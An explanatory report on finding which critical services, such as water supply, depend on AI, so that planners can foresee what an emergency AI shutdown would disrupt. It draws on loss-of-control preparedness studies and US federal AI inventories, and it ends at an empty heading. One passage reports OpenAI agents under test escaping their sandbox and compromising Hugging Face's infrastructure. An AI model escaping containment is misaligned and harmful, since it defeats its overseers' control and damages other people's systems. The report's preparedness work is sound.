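# Mapping which critical functions depend on AI

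## What it means for a critical function to depend on AI

Mapping dependence on AI means finding out which essential services use it and which of those would fail if someone switched it off. The work draws on two fields. Specialists in critical infrastructure have long studied how the loss of one system, such as electricity, brings down others. More recently, AI safety researchers have begun to plan for emergencies in which a government or company has to stop AI systems already running. Stopping a single model on known machines is fairly simple. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, its operator can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware. Stopping a model is harder once essential services depend on it, because shutting it down then damages those services.

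These planners are mostly concerned with loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. The study found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and it asks developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Because an order may come without an agreed trigger and has to take effect fast, there would be no time to call water companies and hospitals to ask which AI systems they run. Participants who rehearsed a similar crisis in the RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also emphasized preparation. Their three priorities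 included having more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place beforehand.

Knowing in advance which critical functions depend on AI may also affect whether decision-makers order an emergency shutdown at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that they would be more likely to authorise one if they knew the harm would be manageable. A survey that found unmanageable harm might make them hesitate, though they would at least know which services to strengthen first.

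### Functions, sectors and assets

A critical function is a service, such as supplying water or clearing payments, whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. Governments have more often counted sectors and assets than functions. A sector is a branch of activity, such as energy or healthcare, and the United States designates 16 as critical. An asset is a particular thing, such as a dam or a substation.

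The first American attempts to list critical assets went badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered each subway station separately. The department's inspector general found many entries whose importance was unclear, and no assurance that the list included the truly critical assets. The contributors had a definition of criticality but no common way to work out what would happen if a given asset stopped working.

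In April 2019 the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of 55 National Critical Functions. CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines them as functions of government and the private sector so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. They fall into four areas, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, counts nine functions under "connect", nine under "distribute", 24 under "manage" and 13 under "supply". The entries in CISA's *National Critical Functions Set* are activities, such as "distribute electricity", "operate core network" and "transport cargo and passengers by rail". CISA (2019) presented the list as a move from a sector-by-sector view of risk to one that cuts across sectors.

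The difference matters in practice for AI. A list of a waterworks' assets will include pumps, tanks and a control room, but may well miss a model that runs on a supplier's computers in another state. The sector is too coarse a unit because it groups the pumps with the billing office. An analyst who starts from the function asks whether safe water still reaches the taps, and must then trace everything needed to deliver it, including any model a supplier runs elsewhere.

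Fifty-five functions are still rather few for this purpose. Kolasky (2021), in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions*, reported that CISA had broken them down into 294 primary and 1,059 secondary sub-functions, and 3,319 across all levels. AI will usually enter at these lower levels, in a task like forecasting tomorrow's demand for water, and a survey that stops at "supply water" would probably miss it. The functions also differ in urgency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a volunteer project that runs until 10 December 2026, starts from a much narrower set that it considers directly necessary to human health and safety, including water and electricity. It plans to map which of the national functions depend on which.

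### The range of things called AI

MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) sorts AI into three roles: a component inside an engineered system, an aid to human work, and a system that operates autonomously. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, judged that most AI in infrastructure at the time was in the first two roles.

The technology varies at least as widely. A forecasting model in a pump controller may consist of a few thousand numbers on a cheap chip and need no network connection. A general model of the sort behind chatbots is usually a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's or a cloud company's computers and is called by customers over a network. The software that uses the model may run on other computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that an AI agent's program and the model behind it ordinarily run on servers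 operated by different firms, so halting one leaves the other running.

Hosted models can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the customer. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It redeployed the publicly released one worldwide on 1 July. A small model in a pump controller would have kept working throughout.

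The example used from here on is an invented water utility that supplies 150,000 people and has three AI systems. The first is a staff chatbot built on a hosted general model, which 300 of the 340 employees use for letters, summaries and questions about regulations. The second is a small demand-forecasting model that runs on a server in the control room and sets the next day's pumping schedule. The third is an alarm for leaks and intruders, which the utility buys as a monitoring service. It compares pressure readings and commands on the control network with normal patterns, and alerts the duty engineer to anything unusual. The alarm is an example of embedded AI, a model inside a product or service that the customer bought for some other purpose, and the utility's managers may not know it contains a model.

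### The removal test

A critical function's dependence on an AI system is how much, and how fast, its output falls when that system becomes unavailable. This differs from how much the AI is used, and a ranking by use would put chatbots first by a wide margin. To apply the removal test, assessors take the AI away, either in a thought experiment or in an actual trial, and determine how much output is lost, how soon, and whether a fallback exists. A fallback is a tested way to keep the function going without the AI, by hand or with simpler software.

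The first of these questions has a precedent. Under a 2013 executive order, the US government listed organisations where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects. According to MITRE, these organisations generally relied on computer systems for vital functions that they could not practically perform otherwise. MITRE proposed the same approach for AI, starting by identifying infrastructure that depends on it. It expected to rely on the expertise of the federal agencies responsible for each sector, because figures on AI adoption by sector were not yet well developed.

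That exercise sorted organisations into those on the list and those off it. Anyone planning a shutdown also needs to know how soon harm would begin after the AI is removed. Let q(t) be the share of normal output that the function still delivers t hours after the removal, and let m be the lowest share that the public can tolerate. The hours to harm are the first t at which q(t) drops below m. The choice of m is partly political. Kolasky gives an example of a threshold for electricity, 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours, and includes the time that consequences take to occur among the things an assessment may consider. The hours to harm are worth calculating twice, once assuming the fallback works and once assuming it fails.

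Without the chatbot, staff can write letters themselves. Letters take longer and a backlog builds up over some weeks, but the water keeps flowing. This result would change if the utility let its paper emergency procedures lapse because everyone now asks the chatbot for them, so it is worth repeating the test as habits change.

Suppose that if the forecasting model stops producing forecasts, the controller repeats its last schedule, which delivers 40 million litres a day, and that the reservoirs hold 20 million litres of usable water. On a mild day demand is also 40 million litres, so the reservoirs don't drain. In a heatwave demand rises to 50 million, the reservoirs lose 10 million litres a day, and they run dry after 48 hours. The fallback is an old set of switches that start the pumps whenever a reservoir drops below a set level. The operators rehearse it every spring. Electricity costs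 more under the fallback because the pumps no longer avoid the expensive hours, but no customer goes without water. Hours to harm depend on demand, so they are better given as a range, or for the worst plausible day, than as a fixed property of the system.

When the alarm fails, the utility loses its means of noticing trouble, but output does not fall, so a trial on a quiet afternoon would suggest that the utility can do without it. Suppose an intruder then changes the setting of the chlorine pump. If treated water takes four hours to reach the first houses, the hours to harm are four, counted from the intrusion. On paper, the fallback is fixed-threshold alarms and a night patrol. But the utility abolished the patrol when it bought the service, and nobody has ever tested the thresholds, so under the definition above there is no fallback.

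Of the three systems, the ones used most are therefore the ones needed least. Hundreds of people open the chatbot every day, while the alarm may alert the duty engineer twice a month. The alarm could matter even more in a real shutdown. In July 2026, as Perez describes, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Intrusions become more likely in an emergency like that, just when the shutdown would remove the alarm.

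### Run-time, build-time and mutual dependence

The dependence in the utility's three systems, if any, is mainly run-time dependence, meaning that the function uses the AI while it operates. Build-time dependence means that AI only helped to make the software. If the firm that wrote the utility's pump-control program used an AI coding assistant, losing that assistant does not affect the pumps. An emergency planner can mostly set build-time dependence aside for the first hours or days. It matters in a long shutdown, when the program needs an urgent repair and the programmers have to work without their usual tools. The forecasting model also has slight build-time dependence. It runs locally, but if its maker retrains it every month on rented cloud computers, its forecasts will slowly become less accurate after those computers are gone.

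Dependence can run in one direction or both. *Understanding Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies*, a guide on the website of Virginia's emergency management department, uses "dependency" only for a one-way relation, as when telecommunications need the power grid. In an interdependency, each side needs the other, as when the energy sector needs water for cooling and processing and the water sector needs energy to treat and move water. AI can be part of either kind of relation. The utility's alarm needs a data centre, and the relation is one-way as long as that data centre gets its cooling water elsewhere. If the utility supplies the cooling water, the two are interdependent, which causes the most trouble during recovery, when each side waits for the other to start.

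### Shutdown-critical dependencies

A shutdown-critical dependency is a reliance on AI that would prevent a shutdown or make the effects of one intolerable. Most dependence on AI would only be a nuisance in an emergency.

The blocking form is easiest to picture at a data centre where engineers arrive to disconnect a model, but the system that checks their identity at the door runs on that same model. This dependence prevents a few people from shutting down the model, even if little output is at stake.

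Dependence on AI can make a shutdown intolerable even when the off switch works, because the consequences either deter people from using it or harm the public if they do. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required AI developers to be able to shut their models down. Perez notes that developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. They could hardly have done so without knowing which services relied on the model, including those that reached it through other firms' products. Perez's proposed reforms include fallbacks that work independently of AI.

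How much harm is intolerable depends on how many functions lose the same thing at once. A utility that loses its alarm can borrow technicians from the next town for the night patrol, but if a thousand utilities use the same monitoring service and it fails, there is nobody to borrow from. This is common-cause failure, in which several functions fail simultaneously because they all rely on one thing. Kolasky lists "dependence on a common technology" as a vulnerability. According to CISA's *National Critical Functions* page on water, the United States has more than 150,000 public water systems. A single utility cannot detect this kind of shared dependence from its own records, however good they are.

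The damage also depends on how much is shut down. An order against hosted general models would disable the chatbot but not the forecasts. For more serious incidents, Gruetzemacher sets out measures that include denying access to computing infrastructure and shutting down networks, and, for the worst incidents, cutting power. The first two could disable the alarm, and a power cut could stop the pumps. In that case, dependence on AI would account for little of the damage, and a map of AI use would be of limited help in predicting it.

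### The dependency record

A dependency record, as this report uses the term, covers what a planner needs to know about each system in six fields: which AI the organisation uses, where it runs, who supplies it, which function it serves, what happens without it, and how soon. The fifth field includes the fallback and whether anyone has tested it. The water utility's records would look like this.

| Field | Staff chatbot | Demand forecast | Leak and intrusion alarm |
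|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI | General language model | Small forecasting model | Model that detects unusual patterns |
| Where it runs | AI company's servers | Utility's control room | Cloud company's data centre |
| Who supplies it | Software reseller; model from an AI company | Pump-control firm | Monitoring firm; model from a sub-supplier |
| Which function it serves | Office work; none critical | Supplying water | Supplying safe water |
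| What happens without it | Slower paperwork; staff write by hand | Pumps repeat the last schedule; level switches take over, tested yearly | Water flows, but faults and intrusions go unseen; no tested fallback |
| How soon | Weeks | 48 hours in a heatwave if the switches fail | 4 hours after an intrusion |

The alarm's third field is complicated because the monitoring firm licenses its model from a sub-supplier. The utility has no contract with that company and may never have heard of it. Yet a shutdown order might well go to the sub-supplier, and if the record listed only the monitoring firm, a planner could not tell from it that the order would affect the waterworks.

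Different people can fill in different fields. A supplier can often name the model and where it runs without knowing what a customer's night shift would do if it stopped. The operators know how the night shift works but may not know that there is a model. Any method of finding AI can be judged by which fields it fills. For example, a list that records the chatbot, its maker and its 300 users still leaves the last two fields blank.

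## How AI enters organisations without being recorded

The water utility's managers can list the staff chatbot, which they chose and pay for, but they may miss the AI model inside the alarm. Organisations mostly record software when someone signs a contract, approves a budget or installs a program. AI can arrive without any of these steps, through updates, inside cloud services and equipment, through suppliers that call other companies' models, or through subcontractors and staff who use it for their work.

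### Software updates and other companies' models

An organisation can start using a new AI model without taking any action. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, runs by default on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts itself. Microsoft says that on 7 January 2026 it also began switching on Anthropic models for most commercial customers, unless an administrator turned them off. It left them off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK, and did not offer them in its government clouds.

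The European exception soon narrowed. Microsoft made Anthropic's models the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for European and British accounts created after 25 March. Itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, gives 4 May as the date for older accounts whose administrators had not changed the setting. In July Microsoft did much the same with models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. Administrators had from 9 to 24 July to refuse, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026).

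Administrators who read Microsoft's notices about these changes know about the new models, and users may too, because Copilot shows when Claude, Anthropic's model, is in use. The purchasing department has no reason to notice. Customers who wanted Anthropic's models used to accept separate terms from Anthropic, which left a document naming the company. Microsoft has withdrawn that option and now supplies the models under its own terms, so a search of a new customer's contracts for "Anthropic" would probably find nothing.

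Copilot, too, can call a model on another company's computers. Microsoft distinguishes the models it hosts from those of an "AI subprocessor", an outside company that handles customers' data on its behalf. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, are available both ways. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, points out that OpenAI's infrastructure can now handle Copilot requests that would otherwise stay on Microsoft's. An order closing OpenAI's own data centres might leave the copies at Microsoft working, and a customer whose dependency record listed "GPT-5.6" but left the "where it runs" field blank could not tell whether it would be affected.

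Customers of smaller vendors may have less information about the model behind a product. The vendor knows which model it pays for, but the customer's invoice shows only the vendor's product. If the vendor's servers call the model, the customer's logs show only traffic to the vendor. Merritt Baer, security chief at Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that companies have "approved" an interface and not the system underneath. She contrasted this with earlier waves of unapproved software, which was at least visible at the edges of a company's network. VentureBeat adds that each new application in those waves brought a new login and a new entry in the logs.

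### Cloud services and equipment

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large number of websites. One of its services uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block requests. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled the model's input file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features. The duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200, which crashed the software that routes traffic, and many sites showed error pages for about three hours.

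The outage shows that requests to a service can pass through a model even when customers bought the service for another reason. It doesn't show that these websites needed the model's scores, because the model had not made a bad judgement. On an older version of the routing software, traffic kept flowing but every request received a score of zero. Websites with rules against bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those that ignored the scores were unaffected.

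Cloudflare's engineers knew about the model, and any customer could have learned about it from the product description. But an organisation whose contractor built its website on Cloudflare might have had neither the Cloudflare contract nor the description. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, found that the failures were concentrated among services that used bot management. It noted that a common dependency of this kind becomes visible only when it fails.

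AI built into equipment leaves even less of a record. The utility's invoice lists a "pump controller", and a model on a chip inside it makes no network calls that a log could capture. The manufacturer's engineers know it is there, and perhaps the installer does too, if the manual mentions it. Public sources tend to describe this route by type of use and seldom by product. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, found that infrastructure operators had long used machine learning to make predictions and detect anomalies. The report found that its use in controlling physical equipment was still fairly limited, and found no explicit example of generative AI there.

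Their search also showed how poor the records were. They read reports by federal departments and often could not tell which type of AI an operator was using. For water, their sources contained no current or near-term examples of AI in control systems or ordinary IT. Yet the same report mentions water facilities among the places where AI detects cyber threats, so the lack of examples is probably due more to gaps in the sources than to an absence of AI at water facilities.

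### Subcontractors and staff

A subcontractor who starts to use AI may deliver the same product at the same price. An engineering firm that reviews a utility's pipe inspection videos, for example, could start using a model for the first viewing from one month to the next, and only the firm would know. The utility would find out if the model became unavailable and the firm no longer employed enough people to watch the videos. Documented cases are scarce, and even careful supplier lists are not designed to record such changes. Microsoft's February 2025 list of subprocessors (Microsoft, 2025) includes more than 30 firms that provide it with contract staff. It gives their addresses and parent companies, but not the tools their staff use.

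Employees can also bring in AI themselves. Pasting a fault code into a free chatbot on a work computer leaves an entry in the network log, and paying for a subscription may leave an expense claim. Using a chatbot on a private phone leaves neither. Most such use matters little, but it would matter if a utility's night shift came to rely on it to diagnose pump faults. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article, argues that decision aids in control rooms often gradually become undocumented dependencies, though it offers no data.

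### A chain of four companies

These routes can be combined. Suppose the firm that monitors the utility's pipes receives too many alerts for its staff to read. One of its employees uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, to make an agent that sorts the alerts and passes the urgent ones to the utility's duty engineer. The employee picks Claude as the agent's model. The utility now depends on the monitoring firm, Microsoft and Anthropic. The utility and the monitoring firm are invented, but Microsoft does offer Anthropic's models in Copilot Studio.

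The utility knows only about the monitoring firm, the one company named in its contract. Microsoft sends notices to its own customers, and the utility is not a customer for this service. The monitoring firm can trace the chain as far as Anthropic if the employee who chose Claude recorded the choice or still works there. Otherwise, Microsoft's notices might not fill the gap, because under the February 2025 arrangements, administrators of its office software in the European Economic Area and the UK automatically received notice of new subprocessors, while those elsewhere had to sign up.

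Anthropic knows that it supplies Microsoft. Microsoft knows the monitoring firm as an account holder, but has no obvious reason to know that the account is used to protect a town's drinking water. An order to stop Claude would go to Anthropic, which could warn Microsoft, which could warn its customers. Whether the warning reached the duty engineer would then depend on the monitoring firm.

### Software that nobody calls AI

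A survey that asks "do you use AI?" could miss the utility's forecasting model, even though its operators see it every day. They call it "the forecast", and people asked about AI today are likely to think of a chatbot. Engineers tend to name software after its job, such as fraud scoring or load forecasting, and some of these uses began before the term AI became popular. Crichton and colleagues trace the automated scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s.

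The wording of a survey can greatly change its result. Until October 2025, the main US survey of businesses, run by the Census Bureau, asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November, the bureau began asking about use in any business function. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), measured use rose almost at once from about 10% to 17% of firms, with no matching surge in actual use.

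Even the new figure may be too low. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives firms a list of eight technologies, including machine learning and image recognition, and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied the European ratio between use in production and use for any purpose to American firms, and predicted that 34% of them used AI. The revised American question produced half that figure. The economists suggest that a single general question with a few examples misses uses that a list would bring to mind. Two special editions of the American survey with more detailed questions did find higher rates.

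The figures for large firms also look doubtful. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of all firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. The other 63% reported no use in any part of the business, but firms of that size commonly use spam filters and fraud checks, which count as AI if machine learning does.

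For critical functions, this kind of error tends to hide the older systems that run equipment. The utility would truthfully answer "yes" because of its chatbot and never mention the forecast. Asking whether any software predicts, classifies or detects unusual patterns would probably reveal the forecast, but it would reveal the alarm only if the respondent knew how the monitoring firm worked.

### How much use goes unrecorded

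Official surveys do not measure unrecorded AI use directly, but comparing surveys of workers and firms gives a hint. Surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the Census Bureau's old question put use among firms at 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of the gap to measurement, and firm size explains some of the rest, so the gap does not show that staff were hiding their use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

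If 35% to 40% of workers use AI, and 32% work for firms that report using it, then at least 3% to 8% of all workers use AI in firms that report none. The true share would be higher, because not everyone in a firm that reports AI uses it. But the surveys cover different people at different times, so the calculation is better evidence that unreported use exists than of how common it is.

Security vendors report much higher figures. According to VentureBeat, a survey by the security company BlackFog found that 49% of 2,000 workers at companies with more than 500 employees had adopted AI tools without their employer's approval. Employers may still know about unapproved tools, however, and using a tool doesn't mean depending on it. BlackFog also has a commercial interest in the problem.

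The same goes for Panorays (2026), which sells software for managing supplier risk. In October 2025 an independent research company surveyed 200 security chiefs at US companies for Panorays, and 15% said they had full visibility into their software supply chains, up from 3% a year earlier. This figure concerns software in general, though it is often cited in arguments about hidden AI. The press release describes the 15% in three different ways and says elsewhere that overall visibility has declined, so it is unclear exactly what the respondents were asked. The figures on how far down the chain companies look are more useful here. Panorays reports that 41% monitor their suppliers' suppliers and 13% track companies beyond those. If that is roughly right, few companies would trace a chain like the utility's as far as Anthropic.

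Even some regulated banks and insurers do not fully understand or document the AI they use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because other companies had made the models. Two years later, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) still found firms without a formal process for approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

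### Different products, the same few models

Developing a leading general model costs far more than most software vendors can afford, so they rent one. A hospital's dictation tool, a bus company's scheduling assistant and a utility's alert sorter can come from three unrelated vendors and still stop working at the same time if the vendors rent the same model. If a town's essential services buy twelve such products, and each vendor rents from one of the same three developers, at least four of the products must share a developer.

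The best figures on this come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the FCA. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms described, and 53% of those they rated as highly material. The three largest providers of hosted models accounted for 54% of reported relationships with such providers, up from 44% in 2024, and the three largest cloud and computing providers for 79%, up from 73%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, which may explain part of the rise. Although 196 firms responded, most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

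The 54% gives a rough measure of overlap. The chance that two randomly chosen model relationships, out of those reported, involve the same provider is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares. It is lowest when the top three providers have 18% each and every other provider's share is tiny, which gives 3 × 0.18², or about 10%. The same calculation for cloud services gives about 21%. These are minimums, and the figure would be much higher in a market with one dominant provider.

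The survey can only count relationships that firms know about. If a bank buys a fraud checker from a small vendor that rents its model from one of the top three, the bank will report the vendor, but the link to the model's supplier will be missing from the 54%. The FCA now expects firms to understand how concentrated their suppliers are, including any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. To do so, a firm needs its vendors to tell it which models they rent.

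## Government inventories of AI use

A government can order its departments to list their uses of AI and publish the lists, which goes further than a bank asking its vendors which models they rent. The US federal government has required an annual AI use-case inventory since 2020. Because the inventory is compulsory and outsiders can check it, it gives a good idea of how much of a dependency record large organisations can fill in about themselves.

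### How the US inventory works

President Trump created the requirement for agencies to inventory their AI uses in December 2020, in an executive order on trustworthy AI. Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the act directs agencies to list their current and planned uses, share the lists with one another and make them public. The Biden administration added questions about risk, and the second Trump administration kept most of the process.

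The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issues the instructions for the inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit their inventories and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, and most basic and applied research. They may also withhold details from the public version where the law allows it, though not simply to avoid embarrassment.

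A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Each purpose gets its own entry, so one model can appear in many entries. OMB's rules explicitly cover embedded AI and AI that a third party developed or bought for the agency. If the invented water utility were a federal agency, its leak and intrusion alarm would therefore belong in the inventory, but the utility could list it only if someone there knew that the alarm contained a model.

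Agencies report common commercial tools on a separate, much shorter list. OMB names 20 everyday uses, such as sorting email, drafting documents, generating code and unlocking phones by face recognition, and an agency can report each one once, however many of its offices have it. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) had only uses from this list to report. For each use, USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a yes or no, a product name such as M365 Copilot, and a rough number of licences.

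This saves a lot of paperwork, and most of the tools resemble the utility's chatbot, whose loss would do little harm. However, the 20 uses also include AI that manages security controls for information systems. The utility's alarm does some of that work, so it could be listed as a single line beside the email sorter. It would need its own entry only if the utility judged it "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

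### The 2025 figures

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, it contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, including 445 that the agencies called high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies. The other 15 may be bodies like the trade commission, which had only commercial tools to report.

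Published growth rates differ widely because there are two totals for 2024. The first edition listed 1,757 use cases, and late submissions raised the total to 2,133, as FedScoop reported. The later count of 3,611 is 105% higher than the first total and 69% higher than the second. The second is the better baseline, since agencies that reported late were presumably already using AI.

Even 69% probably overstates the growth in use. NASA's count went from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the rise did not reflect a major change in actual use. The agency had started to report research and development uses. Excluding NASA from both years reduces the government's growth to about 51%.

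NASA's count had earlier fallen. It was among the two highest in the 2022 inventories, and NASA officials told GAO that a clarified definition of research lowered their 2024 figure. Most of NASA's AI disappears from the 2024 list and returns in 2025, largely because of changes in what agencies had to report.

It is also unclear how many of the systems are running. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts 1,818 in deployment or pilot. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction from OMB's data file, counts 1,040 deployed, 440 in pilot, 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired. These categories cover 3,273 of the 3,611 entries, and agencies left the stage blank for the other 338. The deployed, pilot and blank entries add up to exactly 1,818, so Global Government Forum's figure probably includes the blank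 ones. An emergency planner could be sure only of the 1,480 entries listed as deployed or in pilot.

### Errors in the lists

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the 2022 inventories. Of the 20 agencies that reported any AI, 15 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Some had left out required information, such as whether a system was in use or still in planning. Two had listed things they later decided were not AI. A separate review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not verify whether it had described its entries correctly, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not AI.

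The data have improved since then. In 2025 GAO judged the lists of 11 agencies reliable enough for a general overview of the number and type of use cases. A shutdown planner needs more than an overview, because one wrong entry about a hospital system could matter more than the total count.

Brookings still found many inconsistencies in the 2025 lists. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as use cases, occasionally several times, while others did not. Several agencies, including the State Department, omitted the identification numbers that would let a reader follow a system from year to year. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one of them called it high-impact. More than 85% of the entries for high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information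 about safeguards.

In an emergency, the most serious inventory errors are about whether a system is in use at all. DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The January version listed an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) translation tool as pre-deployment, although ICE had been using it since June 2025. It also listed a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although the system had been operational since September 2024. The July version lists that system as retired. DHS also deleted, without explanation, the entry for an assistant that helps airport security staff answer the public's questions, so readers cannot tell whether the staff still have it.

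The July revision came months late. OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact systems, and required them to update their inventories to reflect this. Otherwise, OMB requires only an annual inventory, though it encourages updates during the year. Suppliers can change their products much faster, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

### Three entries tested against the dependency record

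The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the government, publishes its 2025 inventory as a table on its website. Three of its entries look relevant to an emergency. People sign in to many government services with Login.gov, which uses AI to check identity documents and match them to a selfie. USAi.gov gives other agencies a ready-made chatbot and access to a range of models. The third entry is a plan to use AI in a contact centre that handles more than 2 million public inquiries a year. The following table compares what GSA publishes about each entry with the six fields of a dependency record.

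| Field | Login.gov | USAi.gov | Contact centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI | "Computer Vision"; no model named | "Generative AI"; several models, none named | "Natural Language Processing"; no model named |
| Where it runs | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Who supplies it | Not shown | GSA; model suppliers not shown | Not shown |
| Which function it serves | Online identity checks | Chatbots and models for other agencies, none named | Answering the public's questions |
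| What happens without it | Not shown, but the standard for remote checks effectively requires AI | Not shown | Not shown; AI not yet in use |
| How soon | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Function is the only field filled for all three, and USAi.gov's entry for it is incomplete. If USAi.gov's models became unavailable, every agency that relied on them would be affected at once, in a common-cause failure. A planner would need a list of those agencies and the models each one uses.

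Login.gov's entry has the best clue about a fallback. In describing the problem the AI is meant to solve, GSA writes that the federal standard for checking identity remotely effectively requires AI. Without the AI, Login.gov probably could not accept new applicants online and still meet the standard. The entry does not mention whether applicants could prove their identity in person instead, or whether people with existing accounts could still sign in.

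The contact centre passes the removal test for now, because its AI is still in pre-deployment. GSA calls the centre a mission-essential function that it expects to keep running even in a national crisis. It also hopes that AI will reduce the number of calls, emails and chats, and so lower costs. If GSA then employs fewer people to answer the phones, the centre could lose its fallback, as the utility did when it abolished its night patrol. The inventory entry would not show that the staff had left.

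OMB collects more than GSA's web table displays, but the additional fields would not fill most of the gaps. OMB's form records a model's broad type but not its name or version. It has no field for where the model runs, though the name of an approved IT system could help someone find out. It has a field for the vendor, but none for the vendor's suppliers, what staff would do without the AI, or how soon its loss would cause harm.

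The closest question to one about fallbacks is whether a use case has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". Agencies have to answer it only for high-impact systems in full deployment. AI Analytics found an established fail-safe for 37 of the 445 high-impact entries, work in progress for 81 and no answer for 317. Some of the 317 were not yet deployed, so they did not require an answer. An agency could also answer yes only because staff can switch the AI off when it makes mistakes, which protects people from the AI but does not keep the service running without it.

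Supplier names are often missing too. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* shows that agencies filled in the vendor for 115 of the 445 high-impact systems, and at least 11 of those answers are placeholders such as "AI Service Provider" or "Not available". One Energy Department entry lists the vendor as "Python", a programming language. But officials who know the whole supply chain can describe it in this field. For Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, ICE explained that the supplier is the Japanese company NEC and that ICE has no contract with NEC but uses its technology through another agency, Customs and Border Protection.

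A search for a particular supplier would therefore find some systems and miss others. Government Executive counted 102 use cases with a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 with Anthropic's Claude. Most of the Claude use cases were at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Officials can start with the 25 entries, but an agency that uses Claude through another vendor could have recorded only that vendor.

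### Accountability and continuity

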